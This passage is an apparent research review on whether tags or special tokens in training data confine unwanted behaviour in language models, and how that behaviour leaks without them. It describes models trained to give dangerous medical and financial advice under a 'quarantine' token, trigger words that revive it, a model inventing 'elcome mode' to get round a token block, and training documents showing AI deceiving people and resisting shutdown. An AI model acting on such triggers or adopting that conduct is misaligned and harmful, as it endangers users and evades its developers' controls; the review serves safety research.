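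The idea that models can learn which sources deserve priority comes partly from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). They trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of fact each model stored per parameter. One eighth of the training text was useful biographies, each of which appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk", biographies of so many people that each one appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. The junk cut the storage of useful facts to as little as a twentieth of its normal level. With a special token before every useful biography, storage fell only by half, and after 300 exposures it matched the level reached after 100 exposures without junk. Tagging the junk instead also helped, which is closer to the proposals for tagging bad behaviour. They measured memory for facts, though, and a model can remember a fact without adopting the style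 of the text that contained it.

### Finer labels, and labels after the text

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), from the same Lausanne group as *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested which labels help and whether they must come before the text. It used the same model size and corpus as the earlier paper, with labels on a random 90% of the text. One type of label was a score for educational quality, given either as one of three levels or as a two-digit number. Another described topic and format, using either 576 fixed combinations or another model's free wording. The model given standard training averaged 46.7 on nine tasks.

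| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two-digit number | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Among labels placed before the text, only the detailed ones made training more efficient. A simple yes-or-no tag for deceit would be coarser than any of these, so it probably wouldn't help. It might still control the output. In the earlier study, the fixed topic and format labels didn't make training more efficient but did steer the output effectively. For example, the model wrote that Julius Caesar died because "of his taste in makeup" when given the label for fashion blogs, with a method that exaggerates a label's effect.

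That method compares the model's predictions with and without the label. For each possible next token, let u be its score without the label and c its score with it. The software then uses

u + γ(c − u)

When γ is 0 the label has no effect, when γ is 1 the model follows it normally, and larger values exaggerate its effect. Exaggerating the label raised GPT-4o's ratings of the model's text. Continuations of 50 health prompts scored 8.0 out of 10 without a topic and format label, 8.3 with the right label, and 9.1 with γ raised to 1.5. For history prompts, the scores were 5.4, 5.2 and 7.2.

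A negative γ pushes the output away from the label. A developer could in principle use this to counter leakage by applying a negative γ to the tag for deceit whenever a prompt has no code. Fan and colleagues published one example with a negative γ, about Caesar, but didn't test whether the method suppresses unwanted behaviour.

Putting the label after the text trains the model directly on p(c | x), since it must infer the source or quality from what it has just read. This helped somewhat, but the two-digit quality score worked better before the text. When the score came after the text, the model predicted it very accurately, and the researchers suspect that the model specialised in this at the expense of other skills.

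A tag placed after a deceitful story can't confine the deceit to tagged text, because the model has to predict every word of the story before it reaches the tag. In effect, it learns the story as untagged text. The tag could still help a developer detect deceit once a passage is finished.

*Beyond URLs* also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations after they had read at most 100 tokens of a document without labels. The classifiers tried to recover three properties: the topic, the educational quality, and which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written the text. The standard model did worst on all three. Models trained with web addresses did particularly well on quality and authorship.

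This is the best evidence so far that training with codes helps a model recognise the kind of text when the code is missing. Recognition is the first step towards leakage, but the model may not act on what it recognises. A classifier can find information in a network's activations that has little effect on the network's output.

Putting the same five new tokens before 90% of the text still raised the average, to 47.1, even though these labels carried no information. The model's attention to the tokens varied with the quality of the document but not clearly with its topic or format, so the model had apparently begun to sort text by quality without being given quality labels.

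### Leaving out metadata at random

Some developers avoid a separate cooldown by leaving out metadata at random throughout training. *StarCoder* (2023), a report on a 15.5-billion-parameter model for program code, describes three possible labels for each source file: the repository's name, the file's name, and the repository's number of GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. Each label had an independent 20% chance of appearing, so the model would also work without them. About 51% of files therefore had no label, and fewer than 1% had all three.

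Stars are a rough sign of quality, much like the toxicity scores in the NVIDIA experiment. But popular and unpopular files lost their labels equally often, so the odds formula again predicts no reduction in leakage of careless code.

In the EPFL models' training data, labels sat between an opening and a closing marker, and documents without a label had the two markers with nothing between them. The researchers used the same empty markers when they tested these models without a label. The models had therefore seen this format in training, which makes it easier for them than a prompt with no markers at all. A developer could use the empty markers only for good text, so that they act as a code for ordinary documents. Prompting the model with no markers would then be a separate test.

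Always training a model with metadata doesn't necessarily make it worse at predicting text without metadata. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained some models on news articles preceded by their web address, country and continent, and others on the same articles alone. They tested both kinds with and without this metadata. For models trained on news from a single continent, perplexity was lowest with metadata in both training and testing, and highest with none in either. Models that had metadata only in training fell in between, so they predicted articles without metadata better than models that had never had it.

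That seems to conflict with the drop to 50.3 in the Princeton experiment. The difference may come from the test, because a news article gives the model much more text from which to infer its source than a short question does. The corpus was also much narrower, so the model had fewer kinds of text to tell apart.

Mukherjee and colleagues also wrote 1,700 questions that have different answers in different countries, such as which agency publishes census figures. When the prompt included the country, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with metadata changed its preferred answer correctly for 24.1% of questions, compared with 21.4% for the one trained without it. Without the country, the two versions of each question were identical, so the test couldn't show whether local wording alone would produce the local answer.

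Much larger models have also been trained with metadata. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a model with 196 billion parameters, pretrained on 17.6 trillion tokens. Its account of the metadata strings mentions neither random omission nor a cooldown. Later training on conversations may have taught the model to work without the strings, but that would not necessarily change how it continues a passage that looks like it came from a particular source.

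### Forum prompts without an address

Benchmark averages can't show whether a forum-like prompt brings out forum behaviour more or less strongly in a MeCo model than in a standard one. The effect might be stronger because training with addresses seems to improve a model's internal representation of style and quality, which could let it recognise a forum from fewer words. It might be weaker because, for 90% of training, the address identified the forum before the text began. The model may have tied some forum behaviour to the address, and the short cooldown may not have fully transferred it to the text. The odds formula predicts no difference between the two models.

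Gao and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could test this without training new ones. They would need openings from forum threads that neither model saw in training, and neutral openings for comparison. Both models would continue each opening without an address, and MeCo would also continue it with the forum's address. Comparing how the two models continue the forum openings without an address would show whether training with addresses had increased or reduced leakage.

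## Artificial grammars: how much text replaces a missing code

In an artificial language, researchers can control how much the first words of a text reveal about its source, which nobody can determine exactly for a web page. For *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi and colleagues trained small models on sentences from 32 invented grammars, with codes that described the grammar in varying detail. They then removed the codes and varied the length of the prompt.

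### A grammar and its code

A grammar here is a set of replacement rules. Every sentence starts as the single symbol S. In each round, the rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, and the symbols left after the last round form the sentence.

The paper's small example has two rounds. First, S becomes A B. Then A becomes either 00 or 111, and B becomes either 01 or 101. That gives four possible sentences:

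| | B becomes 01 | B becomes 101 |
|---|---|---|
| A becomes 00 | 0001 | 00101 |
| A becomes 111 | 11101 | 111101 |

Each round has alternative sets of rules, numbered from 0. These sentences use set 0 in the first round and set 1 in the second, so their code is (0, 1).

As an invented example, suppose that set 0 in the second round turned A into 00 or 10, and B into 11 or 011. The code (0, 0) would then stand for 0011, 00011, 1011 and 10011. A prompt that begins with 11 can only belong to (0, 1). But the prompt 001 is equally likely under both codes, and the right continuation is 1 under (0, 0) and 01 under (0, 1). A model that has the code can be certain which is right, but without the code the best prediction gives each continuation a probability of one half, which follows from the mixture formula.

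The actual experiment had five rounds with two sets of rules each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. For every sentence, the researchers chose one set at random in each round. Each round turns every symbol into two or three others, so the sentences are between 32 and 243 tokens long.

Five slots in front of each sentence held the code. One model received only the choice for the first round, another received the first three choices, and a third received all five. A baseline model received none. Mask tokens filled the unused slots. In a random half of the training sentences, masks filled all five slots, as they did when the researchers tested the models without codes.

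Unlike CTRL, these models therefore trained on many sentences without codes. The masked half was a fair sample of all the sentences, so the odds formula predicts that a perfect learner would treat an uncoded prompt the same way whether or not it had trained with codes. Any difference between models trained with and without codes must come from how the network learned.

The models had learned to use their codes. When the researchers supplied them, prediction was substantially better than without them.

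### Five tokens and ten

For the main test, Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the first few tokens of a sentence without a code, had it generate the rest, and checked whether the whole sentence was grammatical. The table gives the share that passed.

| Choices revealed by the code in training | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
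| One | 0.200 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Three | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| All five | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

After five tokens, the baseline model completed about four sentences in five correctly, while the models trained with detailed codes almost always failed. After ten tokens, the three-choice model had overtaken the baseline and the five-choice model was within ten points of it. By 25 tokens, every model scored above 0.8, and those trained with one or three choices led the baseline by six or seven points. At 50 tokens, that lead had shrunk to between two and three points, not much more than the reported spread of the scores.

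The researchers explain this by splitting the task into two skills: working out the code from the prompt, and continuing the sentence as that code requires. Training with codes gives the model more practice at the second skill and less at the first. A long prompt makes the code easy to work out, so the extra practice at continuing the sentence begins to help.

The model whose code revealed one choice did about as well as the baseline after five tokens, although its scores varied widely (±0.159). This is probably because it still had to infer the other four choices from the text, even when it had its code. A tag that marks only whether a document contains deceit is more like this code than the one that revealed all five choices, so it may do little to weaken the model's ability to infer from the text. The metadata in *Step 3.5 Flash*, which gives several properties of each text, is closer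 to the detailed codes.

### Looking for the code inside the network

Higuchi and colleagues also tested whether the models represented the grammar internally. They froze each trained model, ran uncoded sentences through it, and averaged its activations over five consecutive tokens. They then trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to recover the choices from these averages, using 7,000 sentences for training and 1,500 others for the final test. A prediction counted as correct only if every choice up to a given round was right, so guessing would succeed half the time for the first choice and once in 32 attempts for all five.

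After the first five tokens, the probes could recover information about the grammar from the baseline model, but they did about as well as guessing on the models trained with three or five choices. Most of this gap disappeared by 50 or 100 tokens. The researchers found similar results in the other layers they examined.

The probes support the idea that training with codes weakened the models' inference from short prompts. They aren't conclusive, because a linear classifier can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

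### A puzzle in the prediction loss

Despite these results, the models trained with codes did not predict uncoded text any worse. Prediction loss, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the token that actually comes next, was nearly identical for all four models at every position the researchers checked. Five tokens into a sentence, the loss was 0.8867 for three of the models and 0.8866 for the fourth. Ten tokens in, it ranged from 0.7244 to 0.7248.

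The researchers suggest that weaker inference and better use of the inferred code cancel out. Such exact cancellation at every position would be quite a coincidence.

The equal losses are also hard to reconcile with the collapse at five tokens. If the three-choice model starts from five tokens and writes the next five without a mistake, it is in roughly the same position as if it had been given a ten-token prompt, and should finish correctly about 88% of the time. But it succeeds only 7% of the time overall, so it must make a mistake within those five tokens in more than nine cases out of ten. A model that put so much probability on wrong tokens should have had a much higher loss there.

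The scores for one-token prompts are also odd, because even the baseline scored zero. A perfect learner would score 1 at every prompt length, since it could pick any grammar the prompt allows and follow it to the end. The models may have always written the most probable next token. Prompts that begin alike would then get the same ending, and a single early mistake could make all of them wrong. The average loss would hardly change if few real sentences took that path. The exact scores of 0.072 and 0.000 therefore deserve less weight than the general pattern, which the probes also showed by a different method.

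The researchers counted a continuation as accurate if the two sets of rules could produce the sentence in combination, even if it didn't fit the prompt's own grammar. In the small example with the invented rules, 11111 would pass because 111 is a valid A from one set and 11 is a valid B from the other, though neither set allows 11111 on its own.

To measure leakage, a developer needs to check whether the model's continuation matches the prompt's own source, such as whether it continues a deceitful opening in the manner of the deceitful documents. A model fails the grammar test by producing an ungrammatical sentence, which is different from switching to honest behaviour.

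### Why short test prompts may understate leakage

Weak inference would reduce leakage at first, because a model that cannot recognise a story about a deceitful AI from its opening words is less likely to continue it with deceit. But in the grammar experiment, most of this weakness had disappeared after ten tokens when measured by accuracy, and after 50 to 100 when measured by the probes. If models trained on real text behave similarly, a test with short prompts could find little leakage in a model that leaks a good deal when given a full page.

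Most of the toxicity tests described so far used short prompts or none. Prompts in RealToxicityPrompts average about twelve tokens, and Korbak and colleagues used no text prompt in their main measurements. A deployed assistant usually has much more text in its context, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user supplied.

When only part of a domain's text is tagged, prompt length matters even for a perfect learner. In the earlier example, the domain makes up 4% of the corpus, 99% of it is tagged, and each token of the prompt is 1.5 times as probable inside the domain as outside it. An untagged prompt of 12 tokens then has a 5% chance of belonging to the domain, while one of 24 tokens has an 88% chance. A developer who tested only the shorter prompt would conclude that the tag worked well.

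A developer can't use the grammar experiment to decide how long a test prompt should be. Ten tokens of an artificial language don't correspond to ten tokens of English, and the networks were small, with the depth and width of the smallest GPT-2. The 32 grammars were also equally common, and every training sentence followed exactly one of them. In a real corpus, stories about deceitful AI would be rare, and many would share a style with ordinary science fiction. None of the grammars represented a behaviour that a developer would want to suppress.

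### Web text with and without worked examples

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* partly checks this on natural text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi left the code empty and tested their models on nine tasks, first with the question alone and then with five worked examples before it. The table gives the average scores.

| Code in training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
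| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address, then a cooldown (MeCo) | 46.2 | 46.7 |

The average gain from addresses appears almost entirely with longer prompts, at 0.2 points without examples and 1.1 points with five. Adding examples didn't change the standard model's average, but it raised the averages of the four models trained with codes by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Of three further models trained with combinations of these codes, two also improved. This fits the grammar results, in which training with codes hurt performance when prompts were short.

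The pattern is less clear in the individual tasks. With no examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses still beat the standard one on seven of the nine tasks. Its average lead was small mainly because of WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. It scored 54.4 there, and the standard model scored 57.1. Without WinoGrande, the lead would be 0.6 points with no examples and 1.2 points with five, so the longer prompt doubles a lead that already exists.

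The gain with five examples has held up better, since the figure for addresses in *Beyond URLs* is an average over three training runs.

Worked examples lengthen a prompt, but they also show the model what the task is and what an answer looks like, so the improvement may have little to do with inferring a source. Gao and colleagues also measured MeCo's main gain with five examples, and their results can't separate the two effects either. Their model that always had an address in training did badly even with five examples in the prompt. A longer prompt may therefore help only if the model was trained on some text without codes.

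In *Beyond URLs*, probe results were better for the models trained with codes after up to 100 tokens of natural text. In the grammar study, such models had only roughly caught up with the baseline by that point. Both results could be right if training with codes makes recognition harder in the first few tokens and easier later on. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the probes after five, ten and 25 tokens of natural text.

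The same study also ran its topic and quality probes on Qwen2.5 models. The probes were more accurate on a Qwen2.5 model that was similar in size to the researchers' own models but more capable, and more accurate still on a version with 7 billion parameters. More capable models may therefore need less text to recognise a document's type. If so, a prompt length that seems safe for a small model may not be safe for a large one.

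### How much a passage of real text reveals

In *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much text is needed in real prose. They tested whether ordinary Llama models, trained without codes, could identify the first language of someone writing in English. Their method resembles source attribution in CTRL, but uses a sentence naming a candidate language instead of a domain code. They masked names, places and nationalities so that the models had to rely mostly on the writing itself.

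The researchers cut the texts at 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 words. Accuracy generally rose with length, often with large gains between 50 and 150 words. On one set of complete essays, which averaged 348 words, the 70-billion-parameter model picked the writer's first language from nine options correctly 96% of the time. First language is a subtle property, and a model can recognise an insult from far fewer words. But if tagged documents differ from ordinary ones in a similarly subtle way, a twelve-token prompt would probably contain little of the evidence.

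Uluslu and colleagues also asked the models directly which language the writer spoke. For the 8-billion-parameter model on complete texts, this was right only about half as often as comparing probabilities. The model's predictions contained evidence that it didn't fully use in its answers. Leakage depends on how much of this evidence the model uses when it continues the text, which neither method measures.

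A prompt's length is only a rough guide to how much it reveals. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models that had web addresses and country codes in both training and testing with models that had them in neither. On questions whose answer depends on a country the question doesn't name, the codes raised accuracy by 6.7 points for a 1-billion-parameter model and 9.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. The improvement was smaller on questions that named the country, because the name already gave the model much of what the code would have added. Similarly, a one-line prompt that mentions HAL 9000 may bring out tagged behaviour that several paragraphs of neutral office prose would not.

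## A special token meant to confine unsafe behaviour

The codes described so far marked a text's source, topic, quality or toxicity, except for the harmfulness tag in *Safety Pretraining*. In September 2026, O'Brien and colleagues tried a code for AI misbehaviour. They trained a language model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave where a new token is present. They then taught the model to give dangerous advice in conversations that contained the token, and measured how much of the misbehaviour remained without it.

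Inoculation Midtraining is a variation on inoculation prompting that uses a new token. An inoculation prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour in ordinary English, so a deployed assistant may well receive something similar. A new token has no ordinary uses, and a developer can stop the model from writing it. But the token has no meaning at first, and earlier work had found that irrelevant prompts make poor inoculations, so the method uses the documents to give the token a meaning.

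### How the token gets its meaning

The main experiment used the base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. It had four steps:

1. In midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the fine-tuning that makes an assistant, the model trains on 600 million tokens. Half come from documents about the quarantine token, and half repeat earlier pretraining text so that the model keeps its abilities.
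2. The model learns to chat from 200,000 ordinary conversations, none of which mentions the token.
3. The model trains on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. The system prompt, a set of instructions before the user's message, places the model in the quarantine context. It has 64 different wordings, and the token is the main thing they share.
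4. The researchers test the model with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

Another language model wrote the documents, which average about 590 tokens and are mostly transcripts. In one, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI assistant suggests taking ibuprofen and waiting a few days. In a note, a researcher adds that the assistant would have recommended emergency care outside the quarantine context. Other documents show AI systems going "rogue", by deceiving people or protecting themselves from shutdown, or helping malicious users. The main model was trained on an equal mix of risky advice, rogue behaviour and misuse.

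The instructions for writing the documents banned the English word "quarantine", so the model couldn't link the word to the token by seeing them together. The instructions also required the token to appear somewhere in each document, but not necessarily before the misbehaviour, and a token that appeared only in a closing note came too late to confine the harmful advice.

The researchers left the token out of the training objective, so the model learned to respond to it but not to write it. A version that also learned to predict the token showed considerably more unsafe behaviour when tested without the token.

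### Less misbehaviour without the token

One test used 280 new questions about medicine, money and extreme sports, which resemble the conversations with the token. Six other tests measured broader misbehaviour, because fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour often makes it misbehave elsewhere. They included forbidden requests, questions about the model's goals, and situations that invite deception or power-seeking.

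The matched control had the same chat training, risky conversations and system prompts. But it had not trained on the documents, and its vocabulary had no special token, so it processed the token's name as ordinary text.

| Model, tested without the token | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Matched control | 49% | 41% |
| Inoculation Midtraining | 21% | 17% |

These are averages over five versions of the risky fine-tuning, with answers in plain English, German, capitals, verse and Shakespearean English. The control did no better than a model fine-tuned without a system prompt, so the wording of its system prompts alone didn't confine the behaviour.

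When the token was put back in the system prompt, the midtrained model misbehaved about as much as the control did under the same prompt, so the token worked as a control code. It restricted the harmless writing styles in the same conversations much less than the misbehaviour, since the styles appeared almost as often without the token as with it.

Every risky conversation carried the token, so missed tags can't explain the remaining 21%. That stage also contained no examples of good advice without the token, although Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that even a few such examples reduced leakage.

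The documents' subject accounts for only part of the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on documents in which the token made an AI relate everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or made no difference to its behaviour. Training on these harmless documents lowered risky advice by about 9 percentage points and broader misalignment by about 13. The model may associate some of what it learns with any distinctive token that appears alongside it, regardless of what the token means.

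The same recipe did not work reliably at other model sizes. It had no consistent effect at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, it reduced broader misalignment but barely changed the rate of risky advice, and the documents about harmless topics worked about as well as those about misbehaviour. The researchers had tuned their settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so size may not be the cause.

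Adding more documents didn't always help either. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents, while with 1.8 billion tokens the rates were 38% for risky advice and 26% for broader misalignment. The researchers suspect that the model learns the examples of misbehaviour more readily than the statement that restricts them to the quarantine context.

Models trained with ordinary inoculation prompting gave less risky advice than models trained with any version of the new method, and showed about the same broader misalignment. They also preserved the writing styles at least as well. A developer would need some other reason to train on 300 million tokens of documents, such as confining the bad behaviour more tightly.

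### Prompts that hint at the token

To test whether the token confined the unsafe behaviour, the researchers used prompts with an English word in its place, as in "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode." None of the test prompts contained the token.

| Word in the system prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
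| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

The word "quarantine" brought risky advice back to roughly the control's 49% and undid most of the improvement in broader misalignment. Even "sandbox", which isn't part of the token's name, undid more than half of the improvement in risky advice.

Before the risky fine-tuning, the model gave no risky advice and showed 2% broader misalignment under each of the four prompts. The words therefore became cues for bad behaviour only after the model had learned to give bad advice under the token; they are not requests that any model would follow.

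The researchers report this test only for the midtrained model. The control model might also have misbehaved more in "quarantine mode", especially since it had read the token's name as ordinary text. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether midtraining made the model more sensitive to such words or just failed to protect against them.

A second test used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The cue was the form of the user's request. The score rewarded both dangerous advice and obedience to formatting rules, such as ending every sentence with a given word. When the researchers later added new formatting rules to ordinary questions, the midtrained models misbehaved more, even though the token was absent. The new rules barely affected models with an inoculation prompt.

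O'Brien and colleagues suggest that training had tied some of the misbehaviour to the format. An English prompt that asks for dangerous answers may explain the bad answers so fully that the model learns little connection between them and anything else. The token may explain them less fully, so the model also learns to treat the format as a cue.

### Negations and synonyms

If the model understood the token as explained in the documents, it should behave well when told in the prompt that the assistant is *not* in the quarantine context. The researchers tested this on three models trained with the same reinforcement learning but different random seeds.

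One model misbehaved both on risky-advice questions and on a standard set of eight questions about other subjects. Another continued to give risky advice but misbehaved less on the other questions. The third misbehaved less on both sets, but still moderately. None treated the negated prompt as an ordinary one. This suggests that the models respond more to the token's presence than to the meaning of the sentence containing it. The result isn't leakage in the strict sense, because the prompt contains the token.

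For the synonym test, the researchers asked several midtrained models for an English synonym of the token and tried the three most frequent answers in its place. Of these, "quarantine" brought the misbehaviour back most strongly, and it did so fairly consistently on risky advice in two of the three models. The test covered only three models and its outcomes varied widely, so it can't show how often a synonym would work.

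When the software blocked models from writing the token during reinforcement learning, some answers used an invented name for the mode instead. One introduced dangerous advice about a seizure as coming from "elcome mode". Other models called themselves "quarantined". The token was in the system prompt, so this doesn't show that models would enter the mode unprompted. It is still a problem for Dearnaley's scheme, because a model that can't write the official tag may mark the start of a bad passage another way.

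Plain English training prompts can have the same problem with negation. In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". A model trained without this prompt answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name in the format used in training. Most models trained with the prompt gave that answer at most 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt, but nearly always when tested with the training prompt.

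The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. So did "When roleplaying, be funny!", although the rate under that prompt was 0% in some training runs and 90% in others. A developer who tested only one run could easily conclude that a similar prompt was safe.

### Whether the meaning or the wording leaks

Unlike the default prompt, the three cue prompts contain a word related to confinement and put the assistant "in" some kind of "mode". The model was trained on many documents about a quarantine mode, so the "in ... mode" wording could be a cue by itself.

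All three prompts share the phrase, so unless one of the words reduced misalignment, the phrase explains at most roughly the smallest increase in the table, which is 17 percentage points for risky advice and 10 for broader misalignment. By that reasoning, at least 13 of the 30 points that "quarantine mode" added to risky advice came from the word "quarantine". A prompt such as "You are an AI assistant in gardening mode" would separate the effect of the phrase from that of the word more directly.

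Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, ran controls that help answer this question. They first gave a new token its meaning by training only its embedding on about a thousand pairs of answers, one reckless and one safe, to the same request. They then fine-tuned the model on data in which half the examples were harmful and had the token as the entire system prompt, while the other half had other prompts and good answers. Before deployment, they deleted the token from the vocabulary.

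In one control, the token had a random, untrained embedding. A Qwen model fine-tuned with this token gave more dangerous advice than the original model when the system prompt was just the letter z, by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had apparently linked the behaviour to having a single-token system prompt, because the random token had no meaning to link it to. With the same z prompt, a model fine-tuned with the trained token gave less dangerous advice than the original model.

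Another control put the token inside an English sentence, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues did. Africa and Holmes later typed the sentence with ordinary characters in place of the token. The danger score was 0.71 when the token had started out untrained and 0.12 when it had already been trained. The surrounding words can apparently trigger a lot of unsafe behaviour without the token, but much less when the token already has a meaning.

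The token's initial embedding can also cause leakage. On Qwen, when an untrained token began as a copy of the word "thing", typing "thing" brought back nearly as much dangerous advice as the token itself. Starting from "dangerous" instead made the behaviour tied to even a trained token easier to trigger with English prompts. If the quarantine token's embedding was initialised from the words in its name, that could explain why "quarantine" was the strongest cue, even though the word was banned from the documents.

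The other likely explanation is the content of the documents. They describe a controlled research setting, separate from normal use, and a model can connect that description to "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" even if those words never appear beside the token. On this view, a token needs a meaning to absorb the bad behaviour, but if English can easily express that meaning, ordinary words can also trigger the behaviour.

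The tokens of Africa and Holmes, which worked without an obvious English meaning, fit this idea. When asked what the token for reckless sports advice meant, OLMo and Gemma models mostly gave unrelated words. On all three models tested, prompting with the models' own synonyms raised the danger score by at most 0.035 above the original model's.

They suggest that Inoculation Midtraining did less well because it lacked fine-tuning under the trained token. But O'Brien and colleagues did fine-tune with the token in every system prompt. The good examples without the token and the absence of English around it seem more likely to explain the difference, though no experiment has tested either change on the quarantine token.

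### Leakage with no cue at all

The behaviour can still appear without any cue after the token is deleted and made hard to imitate. Africa and Holmes compared this leakage with changes in the model's internal state. They found the direction in which the original model's activations shift when it gives reckless advice. They then measured how far each fine-tuned model had drifted in that direction at the start of an answer, with no system prompt. Models that had drifted further generally leaked more. The rank correlation was between 0.49 and 0.94 across six combinations of model and task, but each correlation is based on only six training methods, so the lower ones are weak evidence.

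The researchers think the token absorbs some of what the model learns from harmful examples, and the rest changes its normal behaviour. Blocking the token can't undo that change. For example, a Qwen model trained with the token to agree with users' wrong answers did so 27% of the time under ordinary prompts, compared with 18% for a model trained with an English inoculation prompt. Yet no typed prompt produced an internal state close to the token's. Measuring activations could therefore help a developer find leakage without guessing the right cue.

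### Content and warnings as cues

The fish-recipe experiment in *Conditional misalignment* used no token or special prompt, so the subject matter was the only cue. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient, while the other 80% were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked it questions unrelated to cooking. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. When the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned, compared with 0% when the question didn't mention the industry.

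Every fish recipe in the training data was poisonous and none had a tag, so the result doesn't show whether a tag can separate a subject from a bad behaviour. A useful follow-up would be to tag the poisonous recipes and add harmless fish recipes without tags. If the fishing-trip question still produced misaligned answers, the tag would have failed to confine the behaviour even under favourable conditions.

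Bad examples can also be labelled with a written warning. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on code with security flaws, with or without warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model wrote flawed code in 16.7% of its answers before fine-tuning, 76.7% after training with the warnings, and 83.3% after training without them. These rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a few dozen answers per condition, so the warnings could have had a modest benefit that the test was too small to detect.

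Every answer from the warning-trained model contained the warning format. The model had learned to write the label along with the flawed code, much as a conditional-training model can write its own "bad" token and then an insult. So the experiment doesn't show what the model would do if the warning were blocked. Enkhbayar found that activations during flawed code looked much the same with and without a warning, which gives some reason to doubt that blocking the warning would be enough to prevent the flawed code.

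### How far fine-tuning results apply to pretraining

A network can link a behaviour to several features that occur together, in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. If prompts that resemble the training data can bring back a behaviour learned in fine-tuning, they can probably sometimes bring back one learned in pretraining. *Conditional misalignment* similarly argues that bad examples in a pretraining corpus are also mixed with a large amount of good text, so cues from those examples may act as triggers.

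The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to pretraining. The risky fine-tuning in Inoculation Midtraining lasted about 60 steps and used one narrow kind of conversation. A pretraining corpus would contain many kinds of AI misbehaviour, along with a lot of untagged text that covers the same subjects but ends well. That contrast should help the model rely on the tag. But a model being pretrained doesn't start out with settled behaviour for untagged prompts, as the fine-tuned model does.

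Another difference is who wrote the training text. In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 was trained under an inoculation prompt to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, prompts that resembled or contradicted the training prompt brought out no broader misalignment. The exact training prompt produced a misalignment rate of 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. Pretraining text comes almost entirely from other writers, so it is closer to the case with the higher rate. However, the advantage of self-written text did not appear reliably in other models.

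Later training can also hide leakage that began in pretraining. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, training it on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation reduced its misaligned answers to almost zero on standard questions. When the prompt asked for a code-like format, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate on standard questions. A pretrained model normally goes through far more chat training, so testers may see very little leakage in the finished assistant, even if the pretrained model would readily continue a story about a deceitful AI.

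Inoculation Midtraining reports a result from before the risky fine-tuning, which is closer to the pretraining question. The model had by then trained on 300 million tokens of documents showing AI misbehaviour, and it gave no risky advice under the default prompt or any of the three cues. But O'Brien and colleagues report no result for that stage with the token present. In their reinforcement-learning runs, even with the token in the prompt, midtrained models were slower to try dangerous advice than models with an English inoculation prompt. That suggests the documents alone did little to make the token elicit such advice. If so, the absence of risky advice without the token doesn't show that the token was confining it.
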